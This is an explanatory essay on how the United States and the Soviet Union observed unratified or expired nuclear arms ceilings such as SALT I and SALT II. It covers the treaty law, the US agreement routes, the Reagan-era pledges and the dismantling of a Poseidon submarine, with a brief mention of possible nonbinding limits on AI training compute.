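# Observing Arms Ceilings Without a Ratified Treaty: SALT II, New START and Proposed Limits on AI Compute

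## What makes an arms limit binding

An arms ceiling is a number of weapons that governments agree not to exceed. Since 1972 the United States has negotiated ceilings on long-range nuclear forces with the Soviet Union and then with Russia. Governments normally put a ceiling in a treaty, which makes it binding under international law, but they have sometimes kept to the limits of an agreement that was never ratified or had expired. The leading example is SALT II, a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1979 and never ratified it, but both said they were keeping within its limits until the United States stopped in 1986. The question of whether to observe limits without a treaty in force arose again in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian nuclear forces, expired. It also arises, more speculatively,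 for artificial intelligence, where governments might make a nonbinding promise to limit the computing power used to train a model if no treaty could pass the Senate.

Lawyers use "compliance" for conduct that a legal obligation requires. "Observance" suits conduct within a limit that has no legal force, or has lost it. A state that breaks a limit owes the other side a legal remedy only if the limit was legally binding, though abandoning a non-binding limit may still anger the other side.

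### What the ceilings count

Nuclear ceilings mostly count delivery vehicles, the long-range missiles and heavy bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. For missiles, they usually count the launcher, a silo in the ground or a tube in a submarine, because launchers are large and hard to hide. But launcher counts alone don't capture the number of warheads. From the 1970s both sides fitted missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which are several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target, so two forces with equal numbers of missiles could carry very unequal numbers of warheads.

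Each side checks the other by national technical means, which are satellites, radars and other sensors that watch a state's forces without entering its territory. Satellites can count silos but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the treaty, the SALT II negotiators dealt with this by a counting rule. Once a side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. Satellites keep working without a treaty in force, but the other side is no longer legally barred from blinding the sensors or hiding things from them.

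### Signature, ratification, entry into force

A treaty gains legal force in stages. Signature settles the text and shows that a government means to seek approval for it at home. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound. The treaty becomes legally binding on its parties when it enters into force, which for a two-party treaty usually happens when the governments exchange documents recording their ratifications. In the United States, the president, not the Senate, ratifies a treaty, and needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. A president who has that consent may still decline to ratify.

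Between signature and entry into force, a weaker duty applies. Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) obliges a state that has signed a treaty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A similar duty covers a state that has ratified and is waiting for the others, provided the wait is not unduly long.

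The United States signed the convention in 1970 but has never ratified it, so the rule binds it, if at all, as customary international law, the general practice that states follow from a sense of legal obligation. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service survey, reports that American courts and the executive branch generally accept the convention as a statement of custom on many matters. It also cites Stephen Rademaker's testimony at a 2016 Senate hearing on the nuclear test-ban treaty, which the United States has signed but not ratified. Rademaker testified that, in the Senate's opinion, the convention departs from custom in important respects. The Federation of American Scientists' history nonetheless applies the rule to SALT II without qualification, stating that each party had to refrain from defeating the treaty's object and purpose while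 it remained unratified.

A signatory need not keep to the treaty's numerical limits, because departing from one of a treaty's terms is different from defeating the treaty. A full party must perform every article. If a signatory had to do the same, ratification would add no obligations, and the Senate's vote would come too late to matter.

SALT II would have capped each side at 2,400 delivery vehicles, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981. Suppose the treaty was still unratified in 1982 and a signatory still had 2,400. It would be 150 over the limit, but it could retire them within a reasonable time of ratifying, and the treaty would still have its full intended effect. If the same signatory had used the time since signing to build a thousand new silos, the other side would no longer get the bargain it had signed. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties plausibly forbids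 the silos and tolerates the 150 extra vehicles, but it sets no numerical threshold for the many arguable cases in between.

A government can also end its duty under Article 18 simply by announcing that it will not join the treaty. The duty protects a treaty that may still enter into force. SALT II would have run only through 1985, so after that year there was little left to protect. Article 18 does not apply to a treaty like New START, which entered into force, ran its term and expired.

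### Five American routes

Under American law, a president has several ways to promise another government that the United States will limit its forces. They differ in whose consent the president needs, whether the promise is binding under international law, and how a successor can get out of it.

The traditional way to make an arms limit binding is a treaty approved by the Senate, and Brookings (2020) notes that arms control usually takes this route. Article II of the Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present, and the Senate may attach conditions that the president must accept in order to ratify. The resulting treaty binds the United States under international law. In 2015 the Congressional Research Service counted around 20 signed agreements over 60 years that affected American weapons or military activities. According to the Federation of American Scientists'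 *Modifying Arms Control Agreements, and More from CRS*, the Senate had voted down only one, the test-ban treaty, and had never voted on three others that it would probably have rejected. The count omits agreements that presidents chose not to negotiate because they expected the Senate to reject them.

International law looks first to a treaty's own withdrawal clause to determine how a country may leave, but whether a later president may withdraw without Congress is an unresolved constitutional dispute. The Constitution provides for making treaties but not for ending them. According to Mulligan, presidents and Congress treated termination as a shared power in the nineteenth century, and presidents increasingly acted alone in the twentieth. When members of Congress sued to stop President Carter from ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979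 without deciding who was right. A lower court did the same in 2002 when members challenged President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Congress may not restrict the president's power to withdraw. Congress has not accepted this. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* describes a provision in the defence authorization act for 2024 that, according to its sponsors, stops a president from leaving NATO without Senate approval.

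A president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, which makes it a congressional-executive agreement. It needs only a majority in each house and binds the United States in international law just as a treaty does. Congress may authorize such an agreement in advance or approve one already signed. In 1972 it approved the SALT I Interim Agreement, a five-year stopgap on offensive missiles, by statute. Some senators have disliked that precedent, and in consenting to several later arms treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate declared that it would consider militarily significant limits on American forces only as treaties. The Office of Legal Counsel held in 2018, about the North American trade agreement, that a president may withdraw from a congressional-executive agreement alone unless the statute behind it restricts withdrawal.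 Some scholars disagreed, and no court tested the point. Congress can also force an exit, as it did in 1986 when it overrode President Reagan's veto of a law directing the Secretary of State to terminate an air services agreement with South Africa.

Presidents also make agreements on their own constitutional authority, called sole executive agreements. These need no approval from Congress and still bind internationally, but their scope is limited. The Supreme Court has upheld them for settling claims against foreign governments, and the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War took this form. Where Congress opposes an agreement and the president's own authority is unclear, Mulligan thinks it uncertain whether the courts would give it effect. Commentators do not dispute that a later president can end a sole executive agreement alone.

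A political commitment is a promise that governments intend to keep but agree is not binding under international law. The executive branch maintains that it can make such commitments on almost any subject without Congress, though Congress has contested the claim for decades, most sharply where American forces were involved. A later president can drop the commitment at any time. While it lasts, the president has to carry it out with existing powers, since a political commitment doesn't change domestic law. The best-known Cold War example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, which had 35 signatories.

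Governments sometimes disagree about whether an agreement they have made is binding. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Washington regarded as a political commitment and Tehran insisted was binding. American regulations presume that an agreement is binding unless its text or history shows otherwise, so officials choose verbs carefully. A Federal Trade Commission official told Bradley and colleagues that State Department lawyers would sometimes approve a draft only if "shall" was changed to "intend to".

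The loosest arrangement is a pair of parallel unilateral statements, in which each government announces its own policy, usually on condition that the other does likewise, without a joint text. In 1980, President Carter announced that the United States would keep to SALT II's provisions as long as the Soviet Union reciprocated, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, made a similar statement. Neither leader needed anyone's consent, including the other's. Such statements ordinarily create no legal duty, and a government can withdraw its statement by issuing another. But in the Nuclear Tests cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France had legally bound itself by publicly announcing an end to its atmospheric tests. The court looked for an intention to be bound, which is hard to find in a statement that depends on the other side doing the same.

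### Two statutes on the president's freedom

Section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, now section 2573 of Title 22, restricts a president's power to limit the armed forces without a treaty. Its present wording, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, bars any action under that act or any other that would "obligate the United States to reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a militarily significant manner, unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress authorizes it in further legislation. A copy updated in March 2026, the U.S. Code's *Policy formulation*, has the same wording.

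The phrase about military significance dates from 1994. The broader version in force during the SALT II years covered any action that would oblige the country "to disarm or to reduce or to limit" its forces, however slightly.

The section's effect depends largely on the verb "obligate". Read literally, the section rules out a significant arms limit by sole executive agreement, because such an agreement creates an obligation without the approval of the Senate or Congress. A president might reply that an agreement resting on the Constitution alone is not an action under any act of Congress, but that would invite the dispute whose outcome Mulligan thinks uncertain. The same literal reading does not restrict political commitments or parallel statements, because they do not obligate the United States to do anything.

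That reading would not have satisfied the Senate Foreign Relations Committee of 1969. In a report that Mulligan quotes, the committee complained of "commitment by accretion", in which presidents repeat a declaration about some country until the nation's honour seems as much at stake as it would be under a ratified treaty. A president who announces a ceiling, retires submarines to stay under it and defends it for six years has limited the armed forces in practice, though not in law. The committee's worry was fair, and the statute's wording does not address it.

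The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress the text of binding agreements that had not gone to the Senate. It did not cover political commitments until Congress amended it in December 2022, with effect from September 2023. The amended text, in the U.S. Code section *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress each month any "qualifying non-binding instrument" and explain the legal authority for it. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary about it. The department must also publish the texts, with exceptions that include classified material.

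The definition leaves out anything concluded or carried out under authorities that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies rely on. A ceiling on missiles is a promise about what the armed forces will do, so an administration that preferred not to report an arms pledge between presidents could argue that this exclusion covers it, though the pledge would otherwise seem to qualify easily. Parallel unilateral statements also fit the definition awkwardly, because it concerns instruments that the United States negotiates, signs or carries out with a foreign government or body. Such statements are usually public anyway.

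The amendment is working unevenly. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) found that the State Department had cited only the president's Article II powers in every published report on non-binding instruments from October 2023 through July 2026. The instruments include a memorandum of understanding signed with Iran in June 2026 and a multilateral declaration on military uses of AI. In the same month the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, made seven recommendations to the department, some of them about late and incomplete reporting. In August a federal judge let a lawsuit over late and missing publications go forward. Even perfect reporting would only inform Congress of a commitment, because the amended act does not provide for a vote on it.

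### Why governments choose promises without legal force

Bradley and colleagues have done the largest study of American non-binding agreements. They sent information requests to more than twenty agencies and built two databases holding over three thousand agreements, from summit communiqués to detailed texts with numbered articles. They attribute the growth of the practice mostly to domestic causes. A president can make a non-binding agreement quickly, on practically any topic and without Congress, and can leave it more easily than a binding one. Meanwhile, presidents have sent fewer treaties to the Senate, from about 23 a year under President Clinton to about five under President Obama. Asked in 2015 why the Iran deal was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee: "Because you can't pass a treaty anymore."

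Bradley and colleagues argue that law enforces few international promises, and that states usually keep binding and non-binding agreements for the same reasons: self-interest, the expectation that the other side will reciprocate, concern for their reputation, and fear of informal retaliation. In one of their cases, William Howard Taft described an arrangement over jurisdiction in the cities at the ends of the Panama Canal as revocable at will, but later administrations went on observing it after Theodore Roosevelt left office. In another, President Biden in 2021 defended leaving Afghanistan on schedule under a non-binding agreement with the Taliban, partly by arguing that missing the final deadline would probably have led to attacks on American troops.

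Arms ceilings fit this account rather well. In practice, a state that catches the other side exceeding a ceiling has no court to go to. Its remedy is to stop limiting itself, which it can do whether or not the ceiling was ever law.

Yet the best reason for doubt also comes from Bradley and colleagues, who argue that binding agreements tend to be harder to abandon, partly because of the approval process that presidents find burdensome. A public debate and a vote show the other government how much Americans support a promise, far better than an official's word does. Breaking a legal obligation may also do more damage to a state's reputation, and the officials Bradley and colleagues interviewed generally preferred binding agreements when they wanted the other side to take its promise seriously. This objection is especially strong for an unratified treaty, because a treaty stalled in the Senate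 has already shown the other government that domestic support is thin.

It is hard to judge from their evidence how much weight the objection deserves. The databases hold the texts of agreements, coded by subject and clarity of wording, and do not measure whether governments kept their promises. They also leave out informal exchanges that produced no joint text, such as the 1980 statements on SALT II. In *Nonbinding International Agreements*, a set of slides for the Council of Europe, Hathaway suggests that where an agreement calls for repeated performance by both sides, each side's performance may give the other enough incentive to comply without law. Launchers meet this condition because they take years to build and satellites can watch the work. Warheads are a harder case because a state can add them to missiles it has already deployed, where satellites cannot see.

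## From the lapsed SALT I agreement to the pledge on SALT II, 1977–1982

The practice of observing nuclear ceilings without a legal duty to do so began with the SALT I Interim Agreement. President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, along with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. The ABM Treaty had no end date, but the Interim Agreement was to last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner.

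### A five-year freeze

The agreement mostly held missile launchers at the numbers each side already had. After 1 July 1972 neither side could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles that can reach one country from the other. The Aerospace Corporation's annotated text, *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, puts the American total at 1,054 and the Soviet total at an estimated 1,618, including launchers under construction.

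Both countries could still add submarine launchers, but only through compensating dismantlement, which meant destroying an old launcher to make room for a new one. In this way the United States could go from 656 submarine launchers to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950. The United States could have 1,710 launchers in total. Senator Dick Clark gave the Soviet total as 2,347 in closed hearings in November 1977, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978).

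Paul Warnke, President Carter's chief arms negotiator, told the same committee that Washington had accepted the smaller number because the agreement did not count bombers and because the United States, which had begun fitting MIRVs earlier, was far ahead in warheads in 1972. He also agreed with Senator Clifford Case that the limits had been acceptable because the United States had not planned to build beyond them. Compliance with a ceiling that a country never planned to exceed is weak evidence of how strong its promise is, and this qualifies much of the American record that follows.

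Congress approved the agreement by joint resolution on 30 September 1972, and it entered into force on 3 October. In an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

By then the two sides' promise to observe the numbers was four months old. On 6 May 1972 the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov had proposed that both governments abide by the two accords from the day of signature. The American delegation agreed, on condition that the understanding would end if either side gave notice that it did not intend to go ahead with approval. The Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty and ICBM Interim Agreement* concluded that this did not violate section 33 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act. It also found nothing in contract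 law, or in the laws authorizing and funding weapons, to stop the president from telling agencies to abide by the accords in the meantime. The opinion dealt with the period before an expected vote in Congress, whereas in 1977 the administration would rely on the same freedom with no vote in prospect.

The American delegation had also warned on 9 May 1972 that failure to reach a fuller agreement on offensive arms within five years could jeopardize the supreme interests of the United States. If that happened, the United States would have a basis for withdrawing from the ABM Treaty, the only SALT accord with no end date. The expiry of the five-year Interim Agreement without a replacement would therefore call the ABM Treaty into question too.

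### Two statements in September 1977

President Ford and Brezhnev had meant to avoid a gap between agreements. In their 1974 statement, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement*, they planned for a new agreement to take over in October 1977 and saw good prospects of finishing it in 1975. Negotiators then got stuck on cruise missiles and on whether the Soviet bomber known in the West as Backfire counted as a long-range weapon. By May 1977, a press report in Papers Past, the New Zealand newspaper archive, was suggesting that the two countries might extend the deadline.

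The United States and the Soviet Union continued to observe the SALT I Interim Agreement without formally extending it. On 23 September 1977, after talks in Washington with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance announced that the United States intended "not to take any action inconsistent with" the agreement's provisions or the goals of the SALT II talks, provided the Soviet Union exercised "similar restraint". He said the purpose was to preserve the status quo while the talks were being completed. Moscow issued a nearly identical statement within days. Neither government set an end date.

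A formal extension would probably have required Congress to vote again on the same unequal limits that it had told presidents, in Jackson's amendment, not to repeat. The administration treated Vance's announcement as a statement of policy that created no obligation and therefore needed no approval under section 33. The Justice Department's reasoning about 1972 supported this view, though it had assumed that Congress would soon vote on the matter.

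Some senators had reason to be suspicious. Case was the Senate sponsor of the Case-Zablocki Act. A memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1976) describes a proposed resolution declaring that any agreement with a significant political, military or economic commitment was a treaty and belonged before the Senate. At the hearing of 29 November 1977, eight weeks after the Interim Agreement expired, Case reminded Warnke that they had disagreed over whether Congress should approve the temporary extension, and raised the concern that it might set a bad precedent. Warnke answered that he had seen no reason why Congress should not act on it. Case said he had interrupted only for the record and let the subject drop. At the same hearing, Warnke said the agreement was "being tacitly observed" although it had technically expired.

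At the same hearing, Senator James Pearson was uneasy about unilateral statements attached to treaties. Warnke replied that a statement about what the other side will do is worthless. In SALT I, he said, the United States had declared that it would regard mobile ICBMs as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, but the Soviet Union had refused to say the same, so Washington could not then accuse it of breaking a promise. Warnke said a statement in which a government commits itself was different, because the other side could hold it to its word. The September statements were of this kind.

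Paul Sarbanes was worried about the planned protocol to SALT II, a set of temporary limits on new weapons that would expire before the treaty did. He thought that when it expired the United States would be legally free to exceed the limits but under pressure to keep observing them, since any departure would look like restarting the arms race. Warnke expected no such difficulty, because Washington could decide at the time whether continued restraint was worth what it got in return. The conduct of the following years supports Sarbanes's general point, that a limit can constrain a government after losing its legal force, better than it supports Warnke's view.

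### SALT II stalls in the Senate

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. The Senate's vote to confirm Warnke as negotiator in March 1977 had been a warning sign. He won by 58 votes to 40, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress > Senate > Vote 41*, but a treaty with the same support would have fallen eight votes short of the required two-thirds majority.

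Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reported one senator's count of 20 colleagues firmly against the treaty, ten likely against it and 20 undecided. If all 100 senators voted, 34 could defeat it, so on that count opponents needed only four of the undecided.

The doubters' best argument was about verification. The revolution in Iran had cost the Central Intelligence Agency the posts from which it monitored Soviet missile tests, and Senator John Glenn, who generally favored arms control, would not vote for a treaty he thought the United States could not check. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* reported that the Soviet Union had also begun sending some missile-test data in code. Defense Secretary Harold Brown replied that no significant violation could go undetected. Carter's White House statement, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic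 Offensive Arms*, cited a Senate Intelligence Committee finding that Moscow would be free to conceal more without a treaty. This was a sound answer to the charge that SALT II could not be verified perfectly, because rejecting the treaty would not have restored the listening posts and would have left fewer rules against concealment.

The treaty also lost support because its limits were modest. The United States had about 2,150 delivery vehicles and could add to them, while the Soviet Union would have to remove roughly 300, some of them old bombers and rockets. Carter had asked Moscow for much deeper cuts in March 1977, without success. Supporters of more defence spending demanded it in return for backing the treaty. The Harvard Crimson's *Pass the SALT* predicted that Carter would win approval, if at all, only by spending more on nuclear weapons, and the administration was already talking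 of a new mobile missile, the MX.

In late summer 1979, news that a Soviet brigade was stationed in Cuba held up the Senate's work on SALT II for weeks. The Foreign Relations Committee endorsed the treaty in November by nine votes to six, one vote short of the two-thirds majority the full Senate would need. Soviet troops moved into Afghanistan at the end of December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, to delay the floor debate.

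The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made a vote impossible, but it is doubtful that Carter would have won one without it. He asked the Senate to delay the vote but did not withdraw the treaty, which preserved both the hope of a later vote and the signatory's duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention.

In parallel statements in 1980, Carter and Brezhnev each promised to keep to SALT II if the other did. These promises went further than the parallel statements of 1977, which had prolonged limits that both countries had formally accepted and were already observing. The SALT II limits had never been law in either country. Keeping to them required little of the United States at first, because the initial ceiling of 2,400 delivery vehicles was well above the American total. The Soviet Union, with about 2,500 in Warnke's 1977 estimate, was over the ceiling.

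### The Reagan administration reviews the limits

Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II as "fatally flawed", and as president he declined to seek its ratification. On 16 February 1981 the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Washington had called the treaty unacceptable and did not intend to submit it. TASS also accused the United States of swindling its European allies, saying they had accepted new American missiles on their territory in return for a promise of ratification.

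Declassified memoranda in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *SALT (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks)* folder show that the Reagan administration had rejected the treaty before deciding what to do about its limits. On 17 February Carnes Lord, of the National Security Council staff, told Richard Allen, the national security adviser, that officials were sending "conflicting signals" and alarming European governments. Lord proposed that for the time being the administration say it was "not against SALT as such", blame the failure on the Soviet build-up and on Moscow's record under earlier agreements, and hold off new talks while it restored American strength. He took no position in the memorandum on whether the United States should keep observing the limits.

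In early March 1981 John Lehman, the Navy secretary, told reporters that the United States was not legally bound by the SALT limits and should not comply with them. The State Department disavowed his remarks the next day and said that, while it reviewed its policy, the United States would do nothing to undercut existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint.

Lehman had a good case on the Interim Agreement, which had expired in 1977, because no treaty rule obliged a former party to keep observing it. His case on SALT II was less certain. A president who calls a treaty unacceptable and refuses to submit it comes close to ending the duty under Article 18, but Reagan sent Moscow no formal notice, and the treaty stayed with the Senate. Even if the duty survived, it did not cover each numerical ceiling. Lehman was plainly wrong only if he meant to include the ABM Treaty,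 which remained fully in force.

In a memorandum of 9 March, Secretary of State Alexander Haig similarly treated adherence to both 1972 accords as a matter of policy, although one was binding and the other had lapsed more than three years before. He asked Reagan to postpone a meeting of the Standing Consultative Commission, the American-Soviet body that dealt with questions about carrying out the SALT accords, from 25 March to 27 May. Haig wrote that the delay would give time to review "the pros and cons of continuing to adhere" to the 1972 agreements.

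Two of Allen's staff, Robert Schweitzer and Sven Kraemer, reported that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior Pentagon civilians who disliked SALT all objected to even this short postponement. The objectors warned that it would look like cancelling part of the peace process just as the administration was asking Congress for a much larger defence budget, and that it could weaken allied support for the new missiles in Europe. They added that it would give Moscow a propaganda advantage when the Soviet Union might be preparing to intervene further in Poland. Allen passed most of these arguments to Reagan but recommended the delay, "regrettably", partly because a newspaper column had already reported the disagreement.

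Abandoning the limits would presumably have done more harm than postponing one meeting by two months. The officials were weighing how a break would look to Congress and the allies, which they could judge even if they thought the treaty a bad bargain. Nobody in these papers defended the SALT ceilings as good ones.

The Soviet government did little to press for an answer. An American analysis of Soviet media, dated 5 August 1981, found that Moscow had rejected any link between arms talks and its conduct elsewhere but was largely ignoring the administration's new negotiating positions. The analysis is in a second Ronald Reagan Presidential Library folder, *SALT (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks)*.

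### The pledge of May 1982

Reagan settled the policy on 31 May 1982, in a Memorial Day speech at Arlington National Cemetery. He said the United States would refrain from actions that undercut existing strategic arms agreements so long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He also announced that talks on reducing strategic arms would open in Geneva at the end of June. He could not easily have proposed deep cuts while discarding the only ceilings on the forces to be cut. This link with the talks became the standard justification for what the administration later called interim restraint.

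There was also a military reason to observe the ceilings, which the Carter administration had set out years before. In 1977 its officials estimated that without a new agreement the Soviet Union could have more than 3,000 delivery vehicles by 1985. Warnke told Sarbanes that for some time Soviet forces could grow by about half with very little growth on the American side, because Moscow had production under way and Washington did not. Even a president who thought the ceilings unfair could accept this reasoning, and one who believed that the United States had fallen behind had more reason to want Soviet forces capped while American programmes caught up. A weakness of the argument was its assumption that the Soviet Union would have built the extra weapons. The 1977 estimate rested partly on past Soviet practice and on guesses about what Moscow thought it needed.

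The American promise changed as it passed from one administration to the next.

| Pledge | Limits covered | What the United States promised | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance, September 1977 | SALT I Interim Agreement, about to expire | "not to take any action inconsistent with" its provisions or the goals of the SALT II talks | "similar restraint" by the Soviet Union |
| Carter, 1980 | SALT II, signed but not ratified | To keep to the treaty's provisions | The Soviet Union does the same |
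| Reagan, May 1982 | "existing strategic arms agreements" | To "refrain from actions which undercut them" | "equal restraint" by the Soviet Union |

In 1977 and 1980 the standard was a set of written provisions, so either government could ask whether the other was observing a given article. Reagan's pledge not to "undercut" agreements set no such standard. Much like a signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose, it left room to argue that a small excess over a ceiling did no real harm. The wording also let Reagan avoid endorsing SALT II, and the phrase "existing strategic arms agreements" covered a lapsed agreement and an unratified treaty without conceding that either was binding.

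The conditions changed less. All three made American conduct depend on Soviet conduct, and none provided for anyone but Washington to decide whether the Soviet Union had met the condition. But Reagan's promise no longer mentioned provisions, so its condition of "equal restraint" allowed a president to take account of Soviet behaviour that broke no numerical limit. Vance's statement had also been a temporary measure until SALT II was complete, while Reagan's pledge had no such endpoint because his administration did not want SALT II completed.

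According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, the Soviet Union responded by again agreeing to abide by the unratified treaty. If so, the Soviet pledge went further than the American one, which was only not to undercut the treaty.

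## How the unratified SALT II ceilings were kept, 1982–1985

When Reagan promised in May 1982 not to undercut the existing arms agreements, he did not say which parts of SALT II the promise covered. Officials in Washington and Moscow worked from the treaty's numerical limits. From then until the end of 1985, the United States stayed under all four main ceilings and the Soviet Union stayed under three. Soviet compliance with the fourth, on the total number of delivery vehicles, became one of several disputes about what it meant to observe a treaty that had never entered into force.

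### Four ceilings, one inside another

SALT II's main numerical ceilings, called central limits, were nested. The widest covered all delivery vehicles. The narrower ones covered weapons that could strike several targets, namely missiles with MIRVs and bombers armed with air-launched cruise missiles. These cruise missiles are small, jet-powered guided missiles released far from the target, and only those with a range above 600 kilometres counted. Within each ceiling, a government could choose its own mix. The table compares the ceilings with the forces that the two governments declared on the day they signed, as listed in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

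| Ceiling | Limit | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All delivery vehicles | 2,400, due to fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| MIRVed missile launchers plus bombers with cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRVed missile launchers | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRVed land-based launchers | 820 | 550 | 608 |

The American total is higher than the figure of about 2,150 from the 1979 debate, probably because the treaty counted bombers in storage. By this count the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 delivery vehicles by the end of 1981 and the United States 33. Both sides had room to grow under the MIRV ceilings, and the Soviet Union had a great deal. Reagan's later complaint that SALT II "codified major arms buildups rather than reductions" (Reagan Library, 1986) was fair for MIRVed missiles.

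The treaty also limited warheads indirectly. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested on that type, which kept the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, at ten. The Federation of American Scientists, a lobby that wanted to keep SALT II, reported in its staff study *Taunting Pandora* (1984) that Pentagon analysts had calculated during the negotiations that the SS-18 might carry 25 to 40. The study's own guess was about 14.

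### Counting from outside

SALT II had no inspectors. Each government counted the other's launchers by national technical means, so the negotiators based the rules on events that a satellite could see. A silo being converted for MIRVed missiles counted as soon as the conversion became detectable. A submarine's tubes counted once the boat began sea trials, and a converted bomber counted once it left the workshop. New submarines with MIRVed missiles had to look different from those without, and neither side could build shelters over its silos that blocked the view. The negotiators counted every launcher in two Soviet missile fields, at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRVed, presumably because the silos there looked alike whether or not they held MIRVed missiles.

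Article XV of SALT II forbade each side to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. The article had no more legal force than the rest of the unratified treaty, but the ABM Treaty, which was in force, contained the same prohibitions for its own verification. Satellites that looked for missile defences also passed over missile silos, so a government that interfered with them would have broken the ABM Treaty too.

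The two sides could take questions about the pictures to the Standing Consultative Commission. They had created it by a memorandum of December 1972 to serve the first SALT accords, so it did not depend on SALT II. The Federation of American Scientists described a case from 1976, when the Interim Agreement was still binding. The Soviet Union had to dismantle 51 old launchers to make room for new submarines, and it fell behind on 41 of them. Before the Americans raised the matter in the commission, the Soviet side acknowledged the delay and said it would finish by 1 June. It also agreed to an American request that no more replacement submarines begin sea trials until then, and it kept both promises.

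Under SALT II, the United States and the Soviet Union were to use the existing Standing Consultative Commission to agree on ways of destroying surplus weapons. At each regular session they were also to report changes in every category of the weapon totals they had declared in 1979. They were to update those totals when the treaty entered into force. It never did, so the treaty never obliged either government to declare a new total, and later disputes over Soviet numbers rested largely on American estimates.

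### The seventh Trident submarine

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had testified that SALT II would have only a "nominal" effect on American programmes. The Navy was bringing in Trident submarines, each with 24 missile tubes, and had to offset them under the old SALT I limits. To offset the first four, it dismantled six Polaris submarines already withdrawn from strategic use. For the next two, the Air Force retired 52 old Titan missiles. None of these weapons counted against the 1,200 ceiling on MIRVed missile launchers, so retiring them made no room for new ones under it.

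By the summer of 1985 the Navy was nearly at that ceiling, and a seventh Trident submarine, the USS Alaska, was almost ready for sea.

| | MIRVed missile launchers |
|---|---|
| Minuteman III missiles in silos | 550 |
| 31 Poseidon submarines with 16 tubes each | 496 |
| 6 Trident submarines with 24 tubes each | 144 |
| Total before the Alaska | 1,190 |
| Total with the Alaska's 24 tubes | 1,214 |
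| Total after dismantling one Poseidon submarine | 1,198 |

The figure of 550 comes from the 1979 declaration, and the submarine numbers come from the Federation of American Scientists. *Nuclear weapons* (Arkin, Burrows and colleagues, 1986), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the same total of 1,198 for American forces in 1986, with 550 Minuteman IIIs and 648 submarine missiles. Of the 648, 360 were Trident I missiles. Seven Trident submarines could hold 168 of these, and the other 192 fill exactly twelve Poseidon submarines, which the Navy had refitted with the newer missile. The refit did not change the count because the old and new missiles both carried MIRVs.

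In June 1985 Reagan decided that the Navy would deactivate a Poseidon submarine as the Alaska put to sea (*National Security Decision Directive 173*, State Department Office of the Historian). The Navy chose the USS Sam Rayburn and deactivated it on 16 September, two days before the Alaska began its trials. Workers at Charleston, South Carolina, filled the missile tubes with concrete and removed the hatches. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Dismantling Sub to Comply With Pacts* (1985) said this was to meet American "obligations" under the two arms treaties, though neither agreement was binding by then.

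The United States was ten launchers below the ceiling, so adding the Alaska's 24 tubes meant retiring 14 launchers. Retiring 14 Minuteman IIIs would have been enough, so the Navy did not have to give up a submarine. It instead gave up one with 16 tubes, which left the total two below the ceiling.

Replacing the Sam Rayburn with the Alaska raised the number of warheads from roughly 160 to 192, because the Sam Rayburn's 16 missiles carried about ten each and the Alaska's 24 carried eight each. The Navy also kept the Sam Rayburn's hull. Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, reported in 1986 in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* that the Navy was converting the boat into a moored training ship. He put the cost of dismantling a Poseidon submarine under the agreed procedures at $20 million to $22 million.

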